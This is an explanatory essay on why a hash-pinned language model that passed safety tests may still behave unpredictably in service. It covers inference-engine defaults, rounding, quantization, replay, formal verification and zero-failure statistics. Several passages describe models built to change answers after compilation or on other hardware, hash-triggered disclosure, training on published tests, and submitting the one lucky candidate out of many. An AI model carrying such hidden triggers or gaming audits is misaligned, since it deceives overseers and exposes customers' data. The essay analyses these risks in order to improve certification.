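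Pape and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. The share that succeeded against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. About 52% succeeded on vLLM, so nobody would have certified this model as resistant even without that variation. Llama resisted consistently across engines, with only 2% of jailbreaks succeeding on vLLM. A shift of 8.9 points would matter most for a model close to a certificate's limit.

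Some of these comparisons involve two hashes, because Ollama and llama.cpp read weights in a different file format. But the conversion can't explain Ollama's low scores, because llama.cpp used the same format and scored within 0.3 points of the reference on both Llama and the DeepSeek model.

### Hidden defaults

Two of Ollama's defaults caused most of its shortfall. One was adding an extra beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text, to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, even though they had told it to leave the prompts unchanged. Removing the token raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.3 points for Llama and 7.4 points for the DeepSeek model. LMDeploy also added the token for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised accuracy from 73.54% to 78.24%. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use the token.

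The other was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logit of any token that has already appeared. In the usual scheme, the software divides a positive logit by the penalty, so 12.4 becomes about 11.3. That drop is 18 times the BF16 step that produced the near-tie between "Queens" and "New". The penalty keeps a model from repeating itself endlessly, but the solution to a math problem has to repeat numbers. Turning it off raised accuracy by 11.7 points for the DeepSeek model and 1.7 for Llama. Pape and colleagues tested each of the two corrections alone, and each left the DeepSeek model 5 to 9 points below the reference.

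An operator who notices such defaults can correct them. Checking the hash won't reveal them, because they are part of the engine, not the model's folder.

After these corrections, the remaining differences come mostly from rounding and are small on GSM8K. With LMDeploy's extra marker removed, every engine except Ollama scored between 78.2% and 78.5% on the DeepSeek model. Differences were larger on GPQA, where each of the 198 questions is worth half a point. Qwen3 30B's scores were very steady on GSM8K but ranged from 40.2% to 45.5% on GPQA. When two tokens had exactly equal logits, LMDeploy picked whichever its parallel threads reached first. Using a fixed tie-breaking rule instead lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimization that consistently helped or hurt scores, and no single layer of the network where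 the differences arose.

The comparison covered different engines, not successive versions of one engine, and an ordinary upgrade probably changes less than switching engines does. But developers can change a default in any release, and an operator who doesn't read the release notes may unknowingly get a new repetition penalty along with a bug fix.

A second study supports the emphasis on defaults, though this partly contradicts the study's own interpretation. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models in five software frameworks on six benchmarks. One framework, LangChain, is a toolkit for building applications around models, and it used the same in-memory copy of the model and the same kernels as the reference. Llama's scores still shifted by 4.9 points on average under greedy decoding, and the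 researchers trace this shift to how LangChain handles prompts. This is a clean example of template drift, since the weights, the engine and the chip were all the same.

Masoudian and colleagues attribute about 39% of the variance between frameworks at default settings to the frameworks themselves, and the rest to sampling and differing defaults. They caution that this is not an exact decomposition. The 39% may well include the effect of a default too. For their Qwen model, vLLM's greedy scores differed from the reference by 2.5 points on average, which they attribute to rounding in vLLM's kernels. However, the reference library's defaults for that model include a repetition penalty of 1.1, and vLLM's don't. Their list of settings for the greedy runs omits the penalty. For the other two models, neither program applies a penalty by default, and the scores were practically identical. If the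 penalty stayed on in the reference runs, part of vLLM's apparent effect comes from mismatched settings.

### Changed text and changed results

Changing only the limit on reply length can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and varied only the maximum number of tokens per reply. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256 and 93.2% with 1,024. The shorter limits cut replies off before the answer.

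A short output limit makes a model look better on a safety criterion, because a model that can write only 16 tokens has little room to disclose a customer's address. In the tests by Masoudian and colleagues, vLLM's default limit was 16 tokens, while Ollama had no limit. A tester who forgot to set a limit in vLLM could, in good faith, certify a model on the basis of 3,000 truncated responses.

The result can also change even if the replies stay the same. Verma scored one fixed set of replies with three rules for finding the final answer, and the scores were 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The loosest rule often picked up a number from the middle of a calculation. A certificate therefore has to identify the program that judged the replies, including its version, as well as the one that generated them.

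More often, the text changes but the score stays nearly the same. Verma switched vLLM between two libraries that compute attention, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and changed nothing else. With a limit of 512 tokens, 55% of Qwen3-8B's replies to 256 math problems differed. Repeated runs with the same library differed on less than 1%, so the switch was almost certainly the cause. Accuracy was 90.2% with one library and 92.6% with the other, a difference of six problems. Verma doesn't treat this single comparison as evidence that either library is better.

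Prefix caching had a similar effect. An engine with this feature stores its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. A customer-service company would want it, since every conversation starts with the same system prompt. But the engine then processes the prompt in different pieces, which changes the order of addition. Verma tested three models on five sets of 200 math problems with the cache on and off:

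| Model | Replies with different text | Right answer became wrong | Wrong answer became right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

These changes nearly cancel out in an average score. They can't cancel out in a certificate that reports no failures, because there are no failures to turn into passes. The useful figure for such a certificate is the number of conversations that went from pass to fail. The rates for math don't apply to privacy, where most conversations probably never come close to a disclosure.

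### Three kinds of equivalence

Engineers often call an optimized model "equivalent" to the original, but the word can mean several things. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) distinguish three meanings for compilers, which translate a model into code tuned for a particular chip. Let M(x) be the list of scores the original model gives its options for input x, and M′(x) the compiled version's list. Then argmax M(x) is the option with the highest score.

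- *Semantic equivalence:* M(x) = M′(x) for every possible input. All the scores match exactly.
- *Decision equivalence:* argmax M(x) = argmax M′(x) for every possible input. The scores may differ slightly, but the same option always wins.
- *Observable decision equivalence:* argmax M(x) = argmax M′(x) for every input in a finite sample, which the tester usually draws at random.

Compilers routinely break semantic equivalence because they simplify the arithmetic. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the original model computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and the compiler shortens this to 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but in double precision, the format most programming languages use, 0.3 − 0.1 comes to 0.19999999999999998.

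Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three widely used compilers, for a CPU and a GPU, and compared each compiled model with the original on 100 random images. The scores always differed, by less than a millionth, but the decisions always matched. These results rule out semantic equivalence (identical scores on every input) and establish observable decision equivalence (the same decisions on the tested inputs). They leave open whether the models have decision equivalence, which requires the same decisions on every input.

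Whether two versions of the software agree on every input usually has to remain an open question, because nobody can try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. If the two versions disagree on one input in a thousand, a check of 100 random inputs will find no disagreement about 90% of the time. Random inputs are also unlikely to include the near-ties where a tiny numerical difference changes the decision.

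Under greedy decoding, each token a language model produces is a decision, so decision equivalence would mean identical text. A certificate usually requires only that the verdicts match, but testers can check those only on a sample. Agreement on ordinary inputs is also weak evidence if the developer might be dishonest. Chen and colleagues show that a developer can deliberately build a model whose answers change after compilation, and Pape and colleagues cite attacks in which a model is built to change its answers on a different hardware platform.

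### The same file at lower precision

Quantizing a model means storing its weights, or computing with them, at lower precision. A company can quantize the weights in advance and save the result as new files, which will have a new hash. But some engines can also quantize a model while loading it. The files on disk then remain the original 16-bit version, while the weights in memory have 8 or 4 bits each. A check of the files against H will succeed, even though the model is computing with weights that the tester never used.

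A simple 4-bit method takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value, and divides it by 7 to get a step size s. It then replaces each weight w with the nearest whole number of steps:

q = round(w / s), and the engine computes with q × s.

Suppose the group contains the weights 0.50, −0.20 and 0.03. The step is 0.50 / 7 ≈ 0.071, so the values of q are 7, −3 and 0. The engine computes with 0.50, −0.214 and 0, so one weight has changed by 7% and another has become zero. These errors apply to every request, and they are larger than the rounding errors in the previous section, which arose during the calculation and were fractions of a percent.

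Operators have a strong incentive to store weights at lower precision. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 15 at 4 bits, so at 4 bits it may fit on one chip instead of several.

It is hard to predict how much behavior will change. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit version stored in its own files. The 4-bit version scored 0.7 points lower on a test of general knowledge, 0.6 higher on math, and 3.0 lower on programming, a difference of five problems out of 164. The 4-bit version of a Mistral model scored higher than the original on all three tests. Verma considers those gains within the noise, and the Qwen differences come from single runs, so neither result supports a general rule. The method used to make that kind of 4-bit version relies on sample data to choose the rounding. Quantizing at load time typically skips this step, so it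 may do somewhat worse.

In the formula y = f(w, s, e, x, r), H therefore fixes w only until loading. A certificate should record the precision of the weights in memory as well as in the file. It should also record the precision of the results that an engine stores for earlier tokens, since the engine can reduce that too.

### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the degradation solely to infrastructure bugs. The company was serving Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPU chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, and a change could cause problems on one platform while the others worked normally.

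One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. At the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A misconfiguration of the TPU servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English question. The remaining bug was in the TPU compiler. Some steps used BF16 and others FP32, so the most likely token could differ between them. A fast, approximate method for selecting the top candidates then sometimes dropped the best one. Anthropic replaced that method with an exact one.

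InfoQ reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had identified the root causes by September 12, weeks after the problems began.

If the weights were intact, as Anthropic's explanation implies, checking their hash would not have revealed the faults. Repeating a set of certified tests might have, but only on the affected servers. Tests on a GPU machine would have missed both TPU faults, and a tester who sent a few dozen requests at a quiet hour could easily have missed the misrouting.

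### Pinning the whole stack

An operator can prevent drift by pinning the stack, which means freezing the version of every component. The usual tool is a container image, an archive that holds the engine and its libraries. The image has its own SHA-256 digest, which a certificate could list next to H. The GPU driver, the chip and the engine's startup options are normally outside the container, so the certificate has to list them separately. For exact replay, Verma would also record the attention library, the state of the prefix cache and the way the engine forms batches, but considers these controls necessary but not a guarantee.

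Papers often leave out details of the software used to run a model. Pape and colleagues examined papers from five leading conferences and found 9,018 that ran open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the engine that ran the model. Of the roughly 5,600 with a usable code repository, about 1,800 didn't specify the software the code needs.

Pinning the stack prevents the unexpected changes seen in the comparison of engines, such as a new repetition penalty or an extra marker in the prompt. It also meets the conditions under which NVIDIA promises bit-identical results from cuBLAS. It doesn't prevent batch effects unless the engine also runs in a deterministic mode, and it preserves any fault already in the stack.

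NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* lists a bug that could make matrix multiplications on Hopper chips, such as the H100, return results that were wrong by more than rounding differences in certain configurations. The bug was present from CUDA 12.8 through 13.2, could affect BF16 calculations, and appeared only when the GPU was running other work at the same time. A tester using an otherwise idle machine might therefore have missed errors that could occur on a busy server with the same pinned software. Installing the patch would correct the results, but the operator would no longer be running the certified stack.

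Security fixes create the same dilemma with higher stakes. An inference engine processes input from strangers, and the operator in the example has connected it to customer records. If someone finds a way to take over the server with a malformed request, keeping the old version to preserve the certificate would endanger the data the certificate is about.

Pinning can also slow the model down. In tests by Pape and colleagues, Qwen3 30B generated 12 tokens per second with the reference library and 137 with SGLang. The reference library may be fast enough for testing, but hardly any company would use it to serve a million conversations a day. Turning off features to make outputs more repeatable can slow serving further. In Verma's measurements, prefix caching made some workloads with long shared prompts 5.4 to 8.3 times as fast, though it made no difference to others. Disabling CUDA graphs, which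 let the chip launch many kernels at once, reduced throughput by 38%. A pinned stack also misses later speed improvements and may not run on the next generation of chips.

Alternatively, the operator can install updates and repeat the tests each time. For the company in the example, generating 3,000 conversations takes about as much computing as four minutes of normal traffic. Judging them costs more, particularly if people read the transcripts. For routine updates, people could read only the conversations whose text changed, which in Verma's tests would have been roughly a third to a half of them. The operator can no longer replay the original tests exactly on the live system, but can fix a known security hole without relying on test results from software that is no longer in use.

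## What does an exact replay prove?

Suppose engineers solve every numerical problem described so far. Anyone who has the files with hash H could then rerun a recorded conversation and get the same reply bit for bit, on any chip and under any load. That would help the company in the example and anyone who audits it, but it wouldn't show whether the model will disclose a stranger's address in a conversation nobody has run yet.

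### What replay is good for

An auditor could use replay to check the company's logs. If a log contains input x and reply y, the auditor runs the model on x again and compares the output with y. A match shows that y is what the model produces for x, so nobody has edited the reply. It doesn't show that a customer ever sent x, or that the log is complete. The company could delete a conversation, or invent one and generate a genuine reply to it.

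For an outsider to reproduce a sampled reply, the log must record the text, the settings, the software versions and the state of the random-number generator when the reply began, as Sokolov (2026) notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. Recording the seed instead of the state is enough only if the software resets the generator in a known way before each reply. If the model uses tools, the log must also include what they returned, since a database they query may have changed in the meantime.

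Replay can also settle disputes. Suppose a customer produces a screenshot in which the model gives out a neighbor's phone number, and the company says the screenshot is fake. If both sides agree on the input, they can run it again and check whether the reply matches. On today's servers, a different reply would prove little, because the customer could attribute the difference to batch size.

Exact replay also lets engineers reproduce a failure, remove one document from the context, and attribute any change in the reply to that edit. If the company secretly switches to a cheaper model, its longer replies will almost certainly stop matching a rerun of H. A single mismatch proves that the record is wrong about the weights or something else. A match on a one-word reply such as "Yes" is only weak evidence that the company ran H, since many models would have given the same reply.

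### From "same function" to "predictable behavior"

The argument that a fixed model must be a predictable one usually goes roughly like this:

1. The hash H fixes the weights.
2. If the settings, software and random draws are fixed as well, the weights define a single function, so the same input always gives the same output.
3. The model passed all 3,000 tests, so it will pass those tests every time.
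4. Its behavior is therefore predictable, and it will not disclose customer data in service.

With perfect replay, statements 1 to 3 are true, but statement 4 doesn't follow from them because the argument uses "predictable" in two senses. In the first sense, an output is predictable if the input determines it, so anyone who has the input can compute it. In the second, an output is predictable if people know something about it before they have the input. Repeatability makes outputs predictable only in the first sense, and a buyer of the certificate wants the second.

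Let F be the function from input to output when everything else is fixed. Repeatability means that each input x has exactly one output F(x). Write C(F(x)) = 1 if that output meets the criterion. The buyer wants this to hold for every x that customers will send. The tests establish it for 3,000 values of x, and extending the result to the other inputs requires a further premise that connects them to the tested ones.

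Being able to compute the model's output for a known input offers some protection. Before the model issues a refund, for example, the company could do a dry run with the payment system disconnected and inspect the result. Because the model is repeatable, the real run will take the same action if the tools return the same replies. But this protection comes from inspecting each action, so the company would have it even if nobody had certified the model.

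### A repeatable function that nobody can foresee

SHA-256, the function that produced H, is more repeatable than any inference engine. It uses only whole-number operations, so every correct implementation gives the same digest on every chip. Yet the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, and nobody knows how to find those characters without doing the computation.

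A customer-service program could compute the SHA-256 digest of each message and disclose a stranger's address whenever the digest, written in hexadecimal, begins with three zeros. Otherwise it would reply harmlessly. One message in 16³ = 4,096 triggers a disclosure, so the program has a 48% chance of passing 3,000 different tests. If it passes, every replay of those tests will match exactly. At a million messages a day, it would still disclose about 244 addresses a day, and the replays would not show which messages trigger a disclosure.

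Unlike SHA-256, which cryptographers designed to have no usable pattern, a trained language model has many. The comparison shows only that repeatability by itself does not justify confidence about new inputs. That confidence requires either testing every input or knowing something about how the function's behavior on tested inputs relates to its behavior on the rest.

### Closed and open sets of inputs

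Trying all of them is sometimes possible. Suppose the company replaces free text with a form that has three fields, each with 50 options. There are 50³ = 125,000 possible forms, about three hours of the company's normal traffic. A tester can run every one and store the replies, and if all of them pass, no form will ever produce a failure. For a closed set like this, replay and prediction come to the same thing. (The company could even delete the model and serve the stored replies.)

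The guarantee holds only if the form is the whole input. If the model also reads the customer's record or a date in the system prompt, each new record or date creates inputs that nobody has tested. The software has to stay fixed too. If an upgrade changed the reply to 1% of the forms, 1,250 replies would be untested.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested closed sets of this kind to find a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, told to answer with only the integer, correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, or 15,876 pairs in all. At the next size it failed, giving 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Rewording the question also changed the horizon, which ranged from 26 to 43 across five phrasings for one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. An exhaustive test therefore covers only the exact wording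 used.

Free text allows too many possible prompts to test them all. With the 100,000-token vocabulary used earlier, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but excluding those doesn't help much. If a long message has 100 places where the customer could choose between two sensible wordings, it has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Running them all at a million a day would take 10²⁴ days.

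### What a finite list of tests leaves open

For any list of tests that a model F passes, another function passes them too and fails on every other input. Define G(x) = F(x) if x is on the list, and let G(x) disclose customer data for every other x. G produces the same transcripts as F on the listed tests and replays just as exactly, so the 3,000 results can't distinguish the two. Adding another million tests doesn't help, because G can be defined the same way for the longer list.

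*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs and must never certify a false claim needs, in the worst case, a number of tests proportional to the size of the input set.

Testing is worth doing because trained models are usually unlike G. Training adjusts one shared set of weights on a huge number of examples, and the resulting model usually treats similar inputs similarly. But to draw conclusions about untested inputs, someone has to define "similar" and show that, for the property in question, the model behaves the same way on inputs that meet the definition.

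One candidate is smoothness. Suppose a classifier sorts inputs into two classes, and its margin m(x) is the winning class's score minus the other's. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change:

|m(x₁) − m(x₂)| ≤ L × (distance between x₁ and x₂).

If a tested input has a margin of 2 and L is 10, every input less than 0.2 away must get the same class, so one test covers all of them.

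This works for some image classifiers but is hard to apply to language models. Distance is a poor guide to meaning, since "Don't send him my address" and "Do send him my address" differ by one word. The limits also multiply from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers could double a difference, L would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and the guaranteed neighborhood would be too small to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues add that forcing L to be small prevents the attention layers from focusing sharply on particular tokens, which the model needs to work well.

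Testers can also gather evidence that the model generalizes. They can check it on fresh inputs drawn the same way as future ones, which supports a statistical claim but not a universal one. Researchers can also look for signs that the model follows a general procedure. Sato tested seven Qwen models on all 9,801 products of numbers up to 99. The smallest made 4,412 errors, of which 58% were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100. The largest made 141, and 90% of them fit this pattern, which resembles a slip in carrying a digit. Sato concludes that larger models rely less on memory and more on something like long multiplication.

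If that is right, correct answers on some products are evidence about others, which is what the reply to G requires. It also suggests that failures will occur in problems with many carries. For privacy, the tester would need comparable evidence that the model recognizes personal data in general and doesn't just avoid the phrasings in the tests, and good results on arithmetic don't provide it.

### Proving a property for a whole region

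Formal verification aims to prove that F(x) meets a condition for every x in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many points, so it does not rely on resemblance between inputs.

A common method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers at each step of the network. Suppose a neuron computes h = max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2a − b lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and so does h. If the network's final margin is h − 1, it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This is always positive, so every combination of a and b in those ranges gets the same class. If the calculated range had included negative values, the result would have been inconclusive, because calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. The software would then split the region into smaller pieces and try each one.

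The number of pieces can grow very quickly. For the most popular kinds of network, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) identify GPU memory as the practical limit in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, because standard tools must fit the weights and the matrices for the ranges on a single chip.

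An annual competition shows what the tools can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, including these:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple physical systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays safe from every starting state within set limits |
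| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the right class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn the network advises |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The class stays the same if each color value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same under small changes to between one and all of the pixels |

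The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. For the small controllers, these results come close to the guarantee for every situation that the buyer of a certificate wants. But a language model with 8 billion parameters is about 58 times as large as the biggest network in the table and 100,000 times as large as the transformers, which are closest to it in design.

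The sentence classifier is the entry most like the customer-service example. One version recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers then draw the smallest box that contains a sentence and its generated paraphrases. The proof covers every point in the box, but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box.

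*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The proof covers one skill, closing quotation marks, on a declared set of inputs. It applies to a circuit the researchers constructed, not to the model's original mechanism. They also found a counterexample outside the declared set.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to write "does not disclose customer data" as a mathematical condition on the output. That is straightforward if the rule is that a given account number must never appear, but much harder if it must also rule out replies that confirm a neighbor's delivery date.

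### Why a proof can fail for the running program

Most of these proofs treat the weights and every intermediate result as real numbers with unlimited digits, but the deployed program rounds them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use. Over the real numbers, the function never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A correct proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases therefore does not hold for the program.

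Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can break certified results. They dimmed each certified image until the verification tool could only just certify it, then searched the certified region for a version that rounding would push into another class. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same network layer and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. With identical weights, one fast method failed on 25 of 32 small color photographs and another on 6.

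*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a tool that is right about the real-number model can still be wrong about the deployed one. All the tools tested in the paper had this weakness. The proof has to describe the deployment environment, including the order of additions.

For honestly trained networks, the practical risk may be small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested three ordinary image classifiers and found no failures among certified test images at the usual distances, although there were counterexamples for changes of about two millionths or less. But after Murray altered one model's weights to inflate its rounding errors, at least 24 of its 9,549 certified images had a counterexample, even though its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A proof over real numbers is therefore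 least reliable when the buyer has reason to distrust the developer.

Murray's remedy is to calculate the largest error that rounding could cause anywhere in the region and require the margin to exceed that error as well. The method takes milliseconds per input and loses relatively few certificates on most of the models tested. It assumes that the chip rounds every operation separately to the nearest value, which the tensor cores in modern GPUs don't do.

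Other researchers try to verify the program's code directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verification tools on 912 problems, which included networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned correct verdicts on 11% of the problems, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. For single functions like SoftSign, the researchers could establish the right answers by testing every possible input, because 32-bit numbers are another closed set, with only about 4.3 billion values.

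Exact replay is useful because it specifies which program the proof is about. The competition's organizers now check every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of the software. They previously allowed a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample to it could in principle both count as correct. Using a fixed version makes the verdicts repeatable, although Ladner and colleagues note that cases extremely close to the boundary could still get different verdicts on another implementation.

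Jia and Rinard recommend that every proof state which implementations it covers, because a faster algorithm or a switch to BF16 can invalidate it. They also suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that every implementation rounds to the same value. The proof and the program would then agree exactly, but the developer would have to train the network for that format, and the new weights would have a different hash.

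## How much do passed tests say about untested inputs of the same kind?

Without a mathematical proof, a tester has to reason from a sample. Suppose the 3,000 test conversations and the million daily ones come from the same deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs the model receives in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose too that the weights, settings and software stay the same. Under these favorable conditions, 3,000 passes make a failure rate above 0.1% unlikely, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 disclosures a day.

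### Zero failures in n tests

Let p be the probability that a random conversation from the deployment distribution ends in a disclosure. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 tests, a model that fails 1% of the time has almost no chance of passing them all, while one that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance and one that fails 0.01% of the time has a 74% chance.

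Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 3,000, the exact formula gives 0.0998%.

Medicine uses the same formula. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and drug-safety specialists call the approximation the "rule of 3". According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a side effect never appeared during a drug's development, because the drug could still cause it.

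| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Disclosures a day at that limit, with a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 95% describes the test procedure. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most about 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on how common bad models are. The 0.1% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate, and the true rate could be zero.

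One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit only from 0.10% to 0.16%, so a perfect record is statistically not much better than a nearly perfect one.

The number of disclosures to expect under this limit depends on how many conversations the model handles. A clinic that used the same model for 100 similar conversations a day would expect at most one disclosure every ten days.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses betting odds to measure how much passed tests show. Suppose a buyer is unsure whether a model fails at rate p or at half that rate. Passing all n tests lowers the odds on the higher rate by a factor that depends on p and n. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, the odds fall to about 7% of their original value if p = 1%, but only to 77% if p = 0.1%. With the company's 3,000 tests and p = 0.1%, they fall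 to 22%, which is useful evidence. If p is one in a million, they fall only to 99.85%, so the buyer has learned almost nothing.

Kaur also calculates where passive testing stops being worthwhile. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean record can't halve the odds once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate the company would disclose 14 customers' data a day.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence per attempt. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then lowers the odds on "unsafe" ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at p = 0.1%. In practice nobody knows the two success rates beforehand, and an attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence. The result also concerns whether the model can resist an attacker,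 not how often it fails with ordinary customers.

### Random samples and chosen lists

The formula 3/n applies only if each kind of conversation is as likely to appear in the test as in future traffic. A tester can arrange this by drawing conversations at random from the company's recent traffic, as long as future traffic is similar.

Most test suites aren't random samples of real traffic. Suppose the tester invents 3,000 conversations in English, but 1% of real customers mix two languages, and the model discloses data in a tenth of those conversations. The true failure rate is 0.1%, but the tests will never detect these failures, even if the tester writes 3 million of them. The 0.1% limit would apply only to the kind of conversations this tester invents. A hand-picked list of difficult cases may well find more flaws than a random sample of the same size, but if it finds none, the tester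 can't infer a failure rate for real traffic from that result.

Tests also provide less evidence when their results are related. If the 3,000 conversations are 300 scenarios in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a scenario always pass or fail together, the tester has only 300 independent results, and the upper limit is 1% instead of 0.1%.

The limit also depends on the judge who reads the transcripts. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines what counts as a failure, so a stricter rule gives the same model a higher failure rate. If the judge misses half of all disclosures, a clean record limits only the rate of disclosures the judge would notice. The limit for all disclosures is twice as high, or 2,000 a day.

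If the test list is published, a developer can also train the model on the tests, either deliberately or because the text of a public benchmark ended up in the training data. This violates the formula's assumption that the tests are independent of the model. In the extreme case, the model is like the function G from the previous section, which passes everything on a known list and fails everywhere else.

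### The best of twenty candidates

Selection can undermine a clean record even if every test is fresh and random. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and runs 3,000 independent tests on each. Each version has a 5% chance of passing them all. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The developer then requests a certificate for the version that passed. The certificate has the correct hash and a genuine record, but that version is no better than the other 19, and a buyer who sees only the certificate doesn't know the others existed. The same problem arises if the developer tests one model 20 times with new conversations and reports only the best run.

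The 64% figure applies if the candidates pass or fail independently. Versions of one base model often share weaknesses, so if they all take the same tests, the chance of a lucky pass is probably smaller.

A tester who knows the number of candidates can correct for it by dividing the permitted 5% by that number, here 20. The natural logarithm of the result, 0.0025, is about −6, so the limit becomes 6/n, which is 0.2% for 3,000 tests. Getting back to 0.1% takes about 6,000 tests per candidate. But only the developer knows how many candidates there were, so drawing another 3,000 tests after the developer has chosen a version is safer. Luck on the earlier tests doesn't help the chosen version pass the new ones, provided the developer gets only one attempt.

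### Commit first, then draw the tests

Even in audits with strong cryptography, it matters whether the model is fixed before the tests are known. Some schemes let a developer prove that a secret model reached a stated accuracy on a given set of tests, without revealing the weights. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can earn a certificate for over 99% accuracy on a known audit set and score below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. They reviewed nine earlier schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The proofs were sound but covered only the tests in the audit set.

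Their remedy has three steps:

1. The developer commits to the model by sending the auditor a short string computed from the weights and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later claim that it belongs to different ones.
2. The auditor draws n fresh tests at random from the deployment distribution and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the committed model on the tests and sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the model met the criterion and reveals nothing more.

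If the tester has the weights, the hash H can serve as the commitment, and the tester can run the model directly. The certificate then only needs to show that the developer fixed H before anyone drew the tests.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how far the result extends beyond the n tests. Let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow, and δ a margin for chance. The auditor accepts the model if its error rate in the tests is at most t + δ. A standard inequality limits the probability that the observed and true rates differ by more than δ to

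2 exp(−2nδ²).

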